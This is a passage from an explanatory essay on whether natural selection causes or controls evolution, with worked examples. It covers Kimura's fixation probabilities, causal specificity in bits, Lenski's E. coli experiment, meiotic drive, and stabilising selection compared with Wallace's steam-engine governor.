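Suppose that A makes an organism's outer wall 2 units thicker, and each unit adds 0.005 offspring on average. Then α is 2 and β is 0.005, and their product is A's 1% advantage. With A and B equally common, Var(X) is 0.25 and W̄ is 1.005, so the average wall becomes about 0.005 units thicker in a generation. Since A adds 2 units to each carrier's wall, its frequency must have risen by half of 0.005, from 0.5 to about 0.5025, which matches the result of the simpler equation.

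Otsuka's model can predict the effect of an intervention, while the Price equation cannot. If the organisms move to a place where thick walls are no help, β becomes zero, and Otsuka's model predicts that selection will stop changing the average. The Price equation also holds in the new place, but it can't be used to calculate the change until somebody has counted the offspring there. In the plant example, the Price equation correctly accounts for the change in genotype frequencies during the unlucky season, but it gives no reason to expect the same change or the opposite one next season, when the seeds scatter afresh. Otsuka's derivation does not apply to the unlucky season, because the soil's effect on reproduction was not independent of genotype.

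This is a good answer to the claim that population genetics doesn't need causes, but a weaker one to the claim that all the causes are features of individual organisms. Every arrow in Otsuka's diagram goes from a feature of one organism to another feature of that organism or to a feature of its offspring. Causalists who hold that selection is a population-level cause therefore need another argument.

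In 2007, Larry Shapiro and Sober proposed testing whether a population-level feature has effects of its own by changing it in whatever way it can change, even if the individuals change too, and seeing what follows. A test that held every fact about the individuals fixed would be impossible to carry out, because the fitnesses in a population cannot change unless something about its members or their surroundings changes. It would also wrongly rule out temperature as a cause. Nobody can heat a gas without changing how its molecules move, but raising the temperature of the gas in a sealed can may still burst the can.

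Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, endorses this defence of higher-level causes and explains why biologists want a concept of fitness. Cockroaches and daffodils are fit for very different reasons, but some general truths hold for both. A 1% fitness advantage changes allele frequencies in the same way whether it comes from thicker walls or a better sense of smell. The statisticalists are right that selection adds no force beyond the causes of individual births and deaths. But heat adds no force beyond the motions of individual molecules, and engineers still control boilers by heating them. On an interventionist view, selection is likewise a cause because changing it changes allele frequencies.

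### Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky's fruit flies

Causalists can also point to experiments. In 1957 the geneticists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published a study of two versions of a chromosome, Arrowhead and Pikes Peak, in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. They founded 20 caged populations from hybrid stock in which each version made up half of the total. Ten populations began with 4,000 flies and ten with only 20. The small populations grew quickly, so the main lasting difference between the two sets was the number of founders.

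About a year and a half later, Pikes Peak had become less common in every cage. Its frequency ranged from 20% to 35% in the cages with 4,000 founders and from 16% to 47% in those with 20 founders.

We would expect chance to produce some extra spread. Twenty flies have 40 copies of the chromosome, so the share of Pikes Peak in a random draw will typically differ from 50% by about 8 percentage points. With 4,000 flies, the typical difference is about half a point. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky thought that chance had also acted indirectly. Small groups of founders differed from one another in their other genes, which affected how well each version of the chromosome did, so drift at the start changed how selection acted later.

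*Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution* (Reisman and Forber, 2005) argues that researchers can manipulate both drift and selection, and that the two manipulations change a population in different ways. Changing the number of founders manipulates drift and alters how much similar populations diverge. Manipulating selection would mean keeping the number of founders the same and changing how much better one chromosome does than the other, which should shift the chromosomes' average frequencies across all the cages. If an experimenter can change drift and selection separately and get different results, both are causes by Woodward's test.

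The fly experiment supports the claim about drift better than the claim about selection. The same version became more common in every cage, which would be very unlikely if neither version had an advantage. But the researchers varied the number of founders, from 20 to 4,000, and not that advantage. To intervene on selection, they would have needed some cages in which conditions favoured the two versions differently. The drug given to the macaque is closer to such an intervention, although that evidence comes from one animal.

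Statisticalists can accept all of these results. The share of heads will usually be closer to half in 4,000 coin tosses than in 20, but no one supposes that a cause called drift acts on the coins. Walsh and colleagues define drift as a measure of how far the actual change in a population departs from the expected change. On that definition, the wider spread in the small-founder cages is the drift, and its cause is the number of flies Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky put in.

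This reply is right about the word "drift", but the experiment still shows that changing the number of founders, which is a feature of a population and not of any fly in it, changed the results. Bourrat (2018), in *Natural Selection and Drift as Individual-Level Causes of Evolution*, criticises Reisman and Forber on different grounds. Bourrat agrees that manipulation is important for identifying causes, but thinks the relationship must also be invariant, meaning that it still holds when other things change. The paper's title describes selection and drift as individual-level causes, so one can reject statisticalism without accepting population-level causes.

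The experiment also shows that a variable can control how much populations differ from one another without controlling the outcome in any one of them. An experimenter could make the cages more varied by choosing 20 founders instead of 4,000, but that choice would be useless for raising the frequency of Pikes Peak to 47% in a particular cage, where it might just as well end up at 16%.

### Fodor's objection about traits that occur together

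The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted selection's causal role for a different reason, first in the essay *Against Darwinism* (2008) and then in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), a book with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Biologists say that selection favoured hearts for pumping, but in the animals selection acted on, the hearts that pumped were also the ones that thumped, so the same animals would have survived if the noise had been what mattered. A breeder could settle which trait was favoured by having one of them in mind, but selection has no mind, and Fodor did not think there were laws of selection that could settle it instead. He concluded that there is no fact about which of the two traits selection favoured, and that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why animals have the traits they do.

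Sober had already described a toy tube containing balls of several sizes, with barriers across it whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. Each size of ball has its own colour, and the smallest balls are green. After a good shake, only green balls reach the bottom. In Sober's terms, there has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones. Intervening on colour shows the difference, because a small ball painted red would still fall through and a large ball painted green would still get stuck.

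Pumping can also be separated from thumping in hearts. Some mechanical pumps move blood in a continuous stream, and patients who depend on them may have no pulse that a doctor can feel. A device that thumped without moving any blood would not keep anyone alive. Fodor could answer that a surgeon can separate pumping from thumping, but that selection never acted on hearts that did one without the other. This is true, but causation does not require such a case. If a flood destroys every badly built house on a street, and all of those houses happen to be red, the flood still destroyed them because of how they were built, even though there was no badly built blue house to compare them with.

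So Fodor's objection does not show that selection lacks causes or effects, but it does point to a limit on what selection can control. Suppose the first organism with a helpful sequence A also has, elsewhere in its genome, an unusual sequence N that has no effect. If offspring inherit the whole genome from a single parent, A and N will spread together. N's frequency then depends on A's advantage, because N would probably have stayed rare without it. But no change in the environment could make A common and leave N rare unless mutation or an exchange of genes first separated them. A person with gene-editing tools could replace N without changing A.

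### Measuring control in bits

The comparison with gene editing suggests that control can be finer or coarser. A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what comes out of the speaker, but only the dial lets a listener choose among stations. Philosophers call this fineness of control specificity. (Ross uses "specific" differently, for control over most or all cases of a disease.) In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015) propose a way to measure specificity with information theory, the mathematics of communication. They apply it to a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, and compare the specificity of the DNA sequence with that of other factors.

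The measure is the mutual information between a cause that somebody sets by intervention and its effect. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and its unit is the bit. Someone waiting for the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If C is the cause and E the effect, then

specificity = H(E) − H(E | C)

where H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect beforehand and H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once the setting of C is known. It is important that C's value comes from an intervention. A barometer's reading normally carries a good deal of information about the weather, but a reading that someone has set by hand carries none.

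Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two environments to put a population in. The first favours sequence A and the second favours sequence B, and the experimenter waits until one sequence has replaced the other. Before anyone sees the coin, A and B are equally likely to win, so the uncertainty about the winner is 1 bit. If the favoured sequence always wins, knowing the environment removes all of that uncertainty, so the environment's specificity is 1 bit.

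Now suppose that the favoured sequence wins with probability 0.9. The uncertainty that remains after learning the environment is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the specificity is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A favoured sequence that wins nine times in ten therefore gives the environment only about half as much control, by this measure, as one that always wins. If the winner is random in both environments, the environment makes no difference and its specificity is 0 bits. Ross's two light switches come out at about 0.92 bits for the one that works 99% of the time and 0.03 bits for the one that works 60% of the time, assuming that people turn them up and down equally often.

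That last assumption is needed because, as Griffiths and colleagues show, a cause has no definite specificity without a probability for each of its settings. If the experimenter uses a biased coin that gives the first environment 99 times in 100, the environment's specificity is only about 0.08 bits, even if the favoured sequence always wins. The biology is the same, but there was little uncertainty about which sequence would win for the environment to remove. Anyone who reports selection's control in bits should therefore say which environments they are comparing and how likely each one is.

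Specifying a DNA sequence usually takes far more than one bit. Each position can hold any of four bases, so specifying one takes 2 bits if all four are equally likely. Ten bases therefore take 20 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,048,576 sequences. A technician who can enter any of these sequences into a DNA synthesis machine has 20 bits of control over the result if the machine makes no mistakes. An environment with two settings has at most 1 bit of control, however strongly it favours one sequence over another.

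Selection could reach 20 bits in other ways. A population might contain over a million different sequences, each favoured by a different possible environment. More realistically, the environment might vary over many successive stages, with mutation supplying new alternatives each time. Twenty independent choices between two equally likely environments could supply up to 20 bits, if each had a perfectly reliable effect on the final sequence that the others did not undo. But the length and complexity of a sequence produced by selection are not evidence of this much control. If the environment was the same throughout and could not have been different, the environment's specificity is zero, even if the sequence is ten thousand bases long. Showing that the environment controlled the sequence in detail would require showing that different environments would have produced different sequences.

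## Testing whether selection fixes which DNA sequences survive

Selection can influence which sequence spreads without determining it. The favoured sequence might replace the alternatives nearly every time, or only slightly more often than it would by chance. Outcome-fixing control requires something close to the first case.

However, "fixing an outcome" has two meanings. Railway tracks determine where a train ends up but can't send it anywhere else, whereas a signaller who can switch the rails at a junction can send it to any of several destinations. People who say that selection fixes which sequences survive usually mean that it works like the tracks. People who object that selection can't choose an outcome are denying that it works like the signaller, so both sides could be right.

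### Controllability

Engineers have a precise version of the second meaning, called controllability, which Rudolf Kálmán introduced. A system is controllable if, for any starting state and any final state, some sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other in a finite time. The definition does not require that inputs can hold the system in the final state afterwards.

Suppose a cart rolls without friction along a straight track, and once a second somebody can change its speed by any amount u. If x is the cart's position and v its speed, then a second later

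x′ = x + v
v′ = v + u

To move the cart from rest at 0 metres to rest at 3 metres, the person sets u to 3 and then to −3, for one second each. The cart is moving at 3 metres per second after the first second, and it is at rest at the 3-metre mark after the next. Two pushes of the right size can produce any combination of position and speed, so the cart is controllable. If a second cart receives the same pushes, the pair is not controllable, because no sequence of pushes can change the difference between their speeds. Selection has the same difficulty with the useless sequence N, because organisms always inherit it together with A.

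A population with only A and B is more like the single cart. The ratio of A to B is multiplied by 1 + s each generation, so anyone who can choose s can raise or lower that ratio. Ignoring chance, if A starts at 50%, holding s at 0.01 takes it to 80% in about 139 generations, and holding s at −0.01 takes it to 20% in about 138. Choosing s could move the population from any mixture of A and B to any other. But no value of s can bring back a sequence that has disappeared, because zero times 1 + s is still zero.

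*Thermodynamics and evolutionary biology through optimal control* (2018) treats fitness in this way. It starts from the replicator equation, a continuous-time relative of the equation for A and B. It treats the fitnesses as a control parameter, which a controller can vary to produce a desired path, whereas biologists usually assume in advance how each type's fitness depends on the make-up of the population.

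Fischer, Vazquez-Garcia and Mustonen (2014) add chance to the problem in *The value of monitoring to control evolving populations*. In their model, one of two alleles has an advantage and would eventually take over. A controller who wants to keep both can reduce or reverse the advantage, up to some limit. The best policy is to do nothing while the favoured allele is below a threshold frequency and to counter its advantage as strongly as possible when it is above. With perfect measurements, this can preserve both alleles for a very long time. The policy is best only on average, since an unlucky population can still lose one of them early.

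In these models selection is the input, like the position of the points on the railway, and the controller is whoever sets it. The same is true of research on steering evolution to a target, such as *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes* (2019). The fact that a population can be controlled through selection is good evidence that breeders and doctors can control it. It isn't evidence that natural selection has the signaller's ability, because the mathematics doesn't include what sets s, or why.

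### How often the favoured sequence wins

The first meaning depends on how reliably an advantage leads to success. If chance played no part, A would always take over the population. At s = 0.01, it would go from 1% to 99% in about 924 generations.

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated what happens when chance does play a part. For a single new copy in a haploid population of N organisms, the probability of fixation is

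(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

in the form that appears in *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*. With s = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the top is 0.0198 and the bottom is almost exactly 1. A new copy of A therefore goes on to replace B about 2% of the time. For a neutral copy, one with no advantage or disadvantage, the probability is 1/N, or 0.01%. The 1% advantage makes the copy about 200 times as likely to take over, but it still disappears 98 times in 100.

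A new sequence is most at risk of being lost at the beginning, when only one organism carries it. That organism can easily leave no offspring for reasons unrelated to its genes. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, put the chance that a single copy vanishes in its first generation at about e^(−(1+s)). That is 36.4% for A and 36.8% for a neutral copy, so A's advantage barely improves its chance of surviving the first generation.

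Once A has many carriers, all their lines would have to die out for A to disappear, and the chance of that falls quickly. Kimura's formula gives these figures for the population of 10,000:

| Carriers of A | Chance of fixation with a 1% advantage | Chance of fixation with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 35 | 50% | 0.35% |
| 100 | 86% | 1% |
| 230 | 99% | 2.3% |
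| 5,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

Selection determines whether a sequence survives once the sequence is fairly common, but it has only a weak effect on one that has just appeared. In a population of this size, 230 carriers, or 2.3%, are enough to count as fairly common. The 924-generation calculation started with 100 carriers, and from that number chance would eliminate A about 14% of the time.

Even a mutation with a very large advantage can die out early. In the infected macaque, the drug-resistant virus had an estimated advantage of about 56% per generation. In the same kind of model, a single copy with that advantage dies out nearly four times in ten. A mutation that keeps recurring gets more chances to spread, which is one reason drug resistance evolves more reliably than any one resistant virus survives.

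Drift has more effect in small populations. Joshi and colleagues place the boundary between drift and selection at an advantage of about s = 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. When s is well below that value, drift overrides selection and the favoured sequence does hardly better than a neutral one. The boundary is an advantage of 0.005% for an effective size of 10,000 and 1% for an effective size of 50. In a population of 50, a new copy of A has a 3.1% chance of fixation, compared with 2% for a neutral copy. If A and B start out equally common there, A becomes fixed only 62% of the time, which gives the environment about 0.04 bits of control over which sequence becomes fixed. Drift can also fix harmful sequences. A single copy with a 1% disadvantage has a 1.2% chance of fixation in a population of 50, but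 practically no chance in a population of 10,000.

These figures assume that population size stays constant. Joshi and colleagues also simulated mutations that change it, for example by making an organism release a substance that makes more food available to every organism nearby. A helpful mutation that lets the population grow can have a chance of fixation much higher than 2s, especially if the growth begins while the mutation is still rare.

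Kimura also considered an advantage, s, that varies at random from one generation to the next. If the average of s is a tenth of its variance, an allele that starts at 1% has only about a 3% chance of fixation, even in a population so large that drift hardly matters. The average advantage is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. This result counts less against the claim that selection settles the outcome, because the allele is lost mostly through a run of generations in which selection goes against it.

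### Where the variants come from

In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested how bacteria become resistant to a virus. They grew many separate cultures of *E. coli* and then exposed them to the virus. If exposure caused the resistance, the cultures should have had roughly similar numbers of resistant bacteria. Instead the numbers varied widely, because in a few cultures a mutation had happened early and the mutant had left many descendants. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, takes this to show that selection made the resistant mutants more common after exposure but did not produce them.

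*Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, by McCandlish and Stoltzfus, describes many models that treat the origin and fixation of mutations as separate steps. These models calculate the rate of evolution by multiplying the rate at which new mutations originate by the probability that a mutation reaches fixation. Suppose that A arises once in a million births. With 10,000 births per generation, a new copy of A appears about once every 100 generations. Since about one copy in 50 reaches fixation, the typical wait for one that does is about 5,000 generations.

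Suppose that another sequence, C, has the same 1% advantage over B as A does but arises ten times as often. C will be the first to take over in about ten cases out of eleven. If A's advantage were 2% instead, C would still spread first about five times in six. Mutation would then have more effect than selection on which of the two spreads first. If A can still arise and spread later, this might only delay it. But if A is useless in organisms that have C, which sequence spreads first permanently determines the outcome.

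The two steps are not completely independent because, as Neander argued, selection can also make a useful combination of mutations more likely by spreading one of them first.

### Lenski's twelve populations

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* is the closest thing to a direct test of outcome-fixing control. It began in February 1988 with twelve populations, six from each of two strains that differed only in a neutral marker. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a flask of fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply for six or seven generations until they run out of glucose. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so all the variation comes from mutation. If selection in this environment determines the outcome, the twelve populations should end up alike.

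Lenski reports that over 50,000 generations, a typical population's fitness rose by about 70% relative to the ancestor, while a typical pair of populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. Genome sequencing also showed strong similarities in which genes had changed. In the populations that had not evolved unusually high mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 2% of the protein-coding genes. But two populations very rarely had exactly the same mutation.

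Other experiments have produced a similar pattern. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* says that gains in fitness are reproducible, but that the exact mutations and their order are typically unpredictable. Whole sequences can sometimes repeat, however. In *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, Bons, Chabas and colleagues (2026) followed four populations of a bacteria-infecting virus for 412 generations. Most genotypes evolved in only one population, but some complete genomes evolved in more than one, and simulations indicated that this was more repetition than neutral evolution would produce. The virus has only about 5,300 bases and a high mutation rate, which probably makes it easier for the same combination of mutations to arise twice.

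The clearest difference among Lenski's populations is in their ability to use citrate. The liquid in the flasks has always contained this potential food, but *E. coli* normally can't take it up when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to do so. Their descendants became dominant there and then diversified (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). At 80,000 generations, the other eleven populations still could not use citrate (Barrick Lab, *80,000 Generations*). *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) says that Lenski at first thought all the populations were following one evolutionary path, but changed his mind when the citrate users appeared.

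Each population has produced billions of mutations, so a general shortage of them doesn't explain the difference. According to Lenski, the bacteria needed an unusual rearrangement of their DNA, which put the gene for a transporter protein next to a switch that turned it on when oxygen was present. To grow well on citrate, they also needed certain other mutations elsewhere in the genome. So the same environment, with the same unused food, led to a major new ability in only one of the twelve flasks.

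In another of the populations, two lineages have coexisted for more than 40,000 generations. One is better at using glucose, and the other is better at using acetate, a waste product that the bacteria release. Lewontin's result that one of two competing types must disappear does not apply here, because each type's relative fitness depends on how common it is. If the acetate users become rare, there is more acetate for each of them. Selection therefore keeps both types in the population, so more than one sequence can survive.

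### How much of the human genome selection constrains

Lenski's bacteria show how far selection determines which mutations survive when those mutations affect reproduction. Most human mutations probably don't affect reproduction. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 9% of mutations in noncoding DNA, the large majority of the genome that does not specify proteins, are harmful enough for selection to act against them. Selection tends to keep harmful variants rare, so an excess of rare variants in a stretch of DNA suggests that mutations there are harmful. The estimate allows for human population history and differences in mutation rates. Correcting for a possible bias lowered it to 7.7%. The paper also cites a comparison of 240 mammal species that put the share for the whole genome as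 high as 10.7%.

By these estimates, selection has little direct influence on which base survives at about 90% of positions in the human genome. Drift and chance associations with nearby sequences matter more there. By contrast, earlier studies that Di and colleagues summarise found that only about 20% of mutations that change a protein are neutral and nearly all the rest are harmful.

The estimates for noncoding DNA may be too low, because they cover only changes to single bases. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants* reports that in roundworms, selection removes most structural variants (larger changes, such as long deletions), even those between genes. A stretch of DNA might work equally well with a different base but stop working if its length changed.

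However, selection does not always determine what happens to the mutations it acts against. Di and colleagues count a mutation as harmful if its disadvantage is more than 0.001%, and about four-fifths of the harmful noncoding mutations have a disadvantage below 0.1%. In a haploid population of 10,000, a mutation with a 0.001% disadvantage would reach fixation about 90% as often as a neutral one, while a mutation with a 0.1% disadvantage would almost never reach it.

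Ponting (2023) writes in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* that "a strong survivorship bias" has shaped human DNA, because important bases have lasted while others have changed. This bias can also make selection look more decisive than it was, because the many helpful mutations that died out after a few generations cannot be counted in the DNA people carry today.

### Sequences that spread by harming their carriers

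In the haploid example, a sequence gains only by helping its carriers reproduce, but sexual reproduction gives it another way. Animals such as mice have two copies of most of the genome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the kind of cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an even chance of reaching any particular offspring. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) uses that term for genetic segments that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if this does nothing for the organism or reduces its fitness. Some of them, called meiotic drivers, do this by getting a better than even chance of reaching each offspring.

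The *t*-haplotype, a version of part of chromosome 17 in house mice, is a well-studied driver. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues explain in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (2026) that the haplotype impairs the swimming of sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy passes it to 90% to 100% of his offspring. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant.

Such a harmful sequence can spread because males with one copy pass it on more than half the time. Suppose they pass it on 95% of the time and females the usual 50%. The average is 72.5%, or 1.45 times the normal rate, so while the *t*-haplotype is rare, it would become more common even if its carriers had 30% fewer offspring than other mice. Once it is common, more mice inherit two copies, and their deaths or sterility halt its rise. The share of wild mice that carry it ranges from zero to about 30%, depending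 on the population.

Maize plants with one copy of the driver *Ab10* pass it to about 70–83% of their offspring when they are the female parent. Plants with two copies produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen, and only about 6% of maize lines carry *Ab10*. Drivers can also disappear by chance while they are rare, like other new mutations, or spread to fixation.

When a driver harms its host, selection favors any sequence elsewhere in the genome that can stop it. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes the resulting arms races between drivers and their hosts. In one species of fruit fly, the suppressor is an altered copy of the driver gene. In another, a driver that kills competing sperm is rare, which *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) attributes to widespread suppressors.

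Whether drivers count against selection's control depends largely on the definition of selection. If selection includes only differences among organisms, the *t*-haplotype spreads in spite of it, and selection does not determine which sequence survives. The *t*-haplotype spreads because of selection if the definition also includes competition among sperm. Dawkins's view of genes as replicators fits this second definition well. Under either definition, a sequence's spread does not by itself show that it was good for the organisms that carried it.

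### How probable the outcome has to be

Supporters of the first claim can reply that control is usually probabilistic and partial. Doctors say that an antibiotic controls an infection even if it fails in one patient out of 20. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects selection's control merely because A sometimes loses. But supporters still have to say how probable the outcome must be, or the outcome-fixing sense becomes no stricter than difference-making control.

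For selection to settle an outcome, the outcome should be very likely with selection and much less likely without it. A high probability isn't enough, because a neutral allele that has reached 99% of a population has a 99% chance of fixation even though selection has no effect on it. A large increase in probability isn't enough either. A's advantage makes a new copy 200 times as likely to reach fixation, so selection clearly makes a difference, but the copy still nearly always disappears.

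Any exact threshold is partly a matter of choice. One reasonable standard would require A to have at least a 95% chance of winning with selection and no more than a 50% chance without it. In the population of 10,000, A would meet this standard when it had between about 150 and 5,000 carriers. It would be too likely to die out if it had fewer, and if it had more, it would probably win even without an advantage, although selection would still remove most of its remaining risk of dying out. In a population of 50 that starts with equal numbers of A and B, A's chance of winning with selection is 62%, well short of the required 95%.

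The claim also needs a defined outcome. In Lenski's experiment, selection plausibly settles whether fitness rises substantially, because this happened in all twelve populations and nobody would expect random mutations to produce it without selection. Twelve successes out of twelve don't quite establish a 95% probability, since a process that succeeded only 78% of the time would still succeed in all twelve populations about once in 20 experiments. The case that selection settles which exact mutations spread is much weaker, and only one population evolved to use citrate.

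Selection can firmly control roughly how many beneficial mutations reach fixation even when the fate of each one depends mostly on chance. If 10,000 different mutations, each with a 1% advantage, arose one at a time in separate populations of 10,000, about 200 of them would reach fixation, and the number would rarely fall outside the range from 170 to 230. Without the advantage, the expected number would be one.

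## Testing whether selection corrects deviations from a target

Feedback control requires the controller to detect deviations from a target and correct them. Railway tracks determine a train's destination, but they can't detect that the train has broken down on the way or get it moving again.

A thermostat corrects deviations from a target temperature. Somebody sets the target, say 20°C, and a sensor measures the temperature of the room. The thermostat compares the two and turns the heater on if the room is too cold. If somebody opens a window, the heater runs for longer, although the thermostat has no information about the window. A timer that runs the same heater from six to eight every morning also affects the temperature, and might even produce 20°C on a typical day, but it would run for the same two hours in a heatwave.

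Selection has no mind, but this alone does not rule out feedback control. Gentry (2020) argues in *Extended Control Systems* that artefacts can be controllers. A camera's autofocus moves the lens until the subject is sharp, while the photographer controls the autofocus by switching it on.

### Dennett's bullet and Kennaway's definition

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished causing something from controlling it by comparing a rifle bullet with a guided missile. Someone who fires a rifle causes the bullet's path but can't correct it if a gust of wind blows the bullet off course. A guided missile can change course in flight in response to new information. Dennett argued that even if the past causes everything people do, it doesn't control them, because it can't monitor them and make adjustments. On this view, evidence that selection causes allele frequencies to change, however strong,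 doesn't show that selection controls them.

Richard Kennaway, a computer scientist, defines control as holding some measurable property of a thing at or near a reference value, despite other influences that would change it. Kennaway's example is making slate tiles. Freezing water splits the slabs, but the water controls nothing, because it would freeze the same way whatever the slate was like. The slateworkers are in control because they do whatever is needed to get thin sheets. This suggests testing selection by asking whether it would have acted differently if the population had been in a different state.

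According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A thermostat connected only to a heater, for example, can't cool a room during a heatwave. Suppose there are eight possible disturbances, and each would lead to a different outcome if the regulator always responded in the same way. A regulator with only two responses can at best reduce the eight outcomes to four.

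### Wallace's steam-engine governor

The comparison between selection and a feedback device is as old as the published theory. In 1858, Wallace sent Darwin an essay, *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, that compared selection to the governor of a steam engine, which "checks and corrects any irregularities almost before they become evident".

A governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which the engine spins. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the valve that lets in steam. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. James Watt borrowed the device from mills because he thought his engines' attendants could not adjust the valve well enough by hand.

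Wallace wanted to explain why animals that are weak in one respect tend to be strong in another, such as birds with weak feet and powerful wings. He argued that an animal with a weakness and nothing to make up for it would struggle from the start, so its kind would soon die out. The biologist John Reiss, commenting on the essay, credits Gregory Bateson with pointing out that this describes a negative feedback loop that keeps organisms suited to their conditions.

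Wallace's essay also covers animals that breeders have changed, such as racehorses with great speed but little endurance and pigs that fatten quickly. He expected that such animals, if turned loose on the pampas, would either die out or return within a few generations to something near the wild type. Such a return would resemble a room going back to 20°C after someone closes the window.

But Wallace's main thesis, as the essay's title indicates, is that varieties can keep moving away from the original type without definite limit. A working governor would prevent an engine's speed from drifting like that. So if selection regulates anything in Wallace's account, it regulates how well animals suit their conditions, not any particular form of body.

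### How stabilising selection closes a gap

The best case for feedback comes from stabilising selection, which favours intermediate values of a trait over extreme ones. Human birth weight is a common example, because without modern medicine very small and very large babies die more often than those in between. Biologists often model this with a bell-shaped curve, in which fitness is highest at some optimum and falls away on both sides. In one generation, the population's average then changes by

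Δz̄ = G(θ − z̄) / (ω² + P)

Here z̄ is the average value of the trait, Δz̄ is its change in one generation, and θ is the optimum. P is the variance of the trait, which measures how much individuals differ. G is the part of that variance due to the additive effects of genes that parents pass on to their offspring. ω is the width of the fitness curve, so a larger ω² means weaker selection.

The formula multiplies the effect of selection on parents by the fraction of that effect their offspring inherit. Individuals near the optimum leave more offspring, so the average among parents, counting each parent once per offspring, differs from the population average by P(θ − z̄)/(ω² + P). Offspring inherit only a fraction G/P of that difference, because some of what made their parents successful was not genetic.

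Suppose the trait is shell thickness, with G = 0.5, P = 1 and ω² = 24. An animal whose shell is one unit too thick or too thin then leaves about 2% fewer offspring than one at the optimum. Each generation closes 0.5/25, or 2%, of the gap between the average and the optimum. If the average shell starts 5 units too thin, it gets 0.1 units thicker in the first generation. After 50 generations, about 36% of the gap (0.98⁵⁰) remains, or 1.8 units. If the average shell starts 5 units too thick, selection makes it thinner at the same rate.

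This passes the test that the freezing water failed, because both the direction and the size of the change depend on where the population is. Engineers call this proportional control. Selection also counteracts a continuing disturbance, as Kennaway's definition requires. Suppose new mutations make the average shell 0.02 units thinner every generation. Without selection, the average would fall by a unit every 50 generations. With selection, it settles about 1 unit below the optimum, where closing 2% of the gap each generation cancels the effect of the mutations. A simple governor has a similar fault, letting an engine settle at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load.

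The correction is much slower than Wallace's phrase suggests. Selection can remove a badly deformed animal at once, but the average takes 34 generations to get halfway to the optimum. The correction also depends on inherited variation, so if G is zero, the average does not move, however large the gap. This is the biological version of Ashby's limit, and the eleven of Lenski's populations that never evolved to use citrate are an example.

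Selection that favours whichever type is rare, as with Lenski's glucose and acetate users, can also keep a population near a balance between the types. By contrast, selection does not correct deviations when one type's advantage is constant. Sequence A has the same 1% advantage over B whether 10% or 90% of the population carries it, so selection always pushes A's share upward. If an accident kills many of A's carriers, A's share will rise again afterwards, but it was already rising before the accident.

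### Would the objections disqualify a governor?

One objection to the case for feedback is that the environment, rather than selection, sets the optimum. This can't be decisive, because a governor's speed is also set from outside, by an engineer who chooses the weights and adjusts the linkage. But a colder winter leaves a thermostat's reference at 20°C, even though more heating is needed to reach it, whereas a colder climate may change which thickness of fur is best. Selection will then move the population towards the new optimum, so it does not permanently maintain any particular thickness.

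A second objection is that nothing compares the trait with the optimum, but requiring an explicit comparison would also mean that a governor has no feedback control over an engine. Nothing in a governor calculates the difference between two speeds. The balls rise or fall until their weight balances the effect of their spinning, and the valve moves with them.

If this defence of selection rests only on the formula, it also applies to a cup of coffee cooling in a room. The coffee loses roughly the same fraction of its excess heat each minute, just as the shells lose 2% of their gap each generation, and if somebody reheats it, it cools again. Yet few people would say that the room has feedback control over the coffee, since the coffee returns to room temperature without anything detecting the difference.

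Two features distinguish the governor from the coffee. One is that an engineer can disconnect the linkage and leave the engine running without correction. Domestication can similarly stop selection from correcting some traits while the animals go on breeding. Wallace pointed out that people feed and shelter domestic animals, so variations that would be fatal in the wild have as good a chance of continuing as any others.

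The governor's other distinguishing feature is a part that registers the deviation. The height of the balls depends on the engine's speed, and the balls are separate from the steam whose flow they regulate. A counterpart is hard to find in the shells. Each animal lives or dies according to its own shell, and nothing registers the population's average before those deaths change it. The deaths and births serve as both the sensor and the heater. This objection is better than the other two because it doesn't also rule out the governor as a controller.

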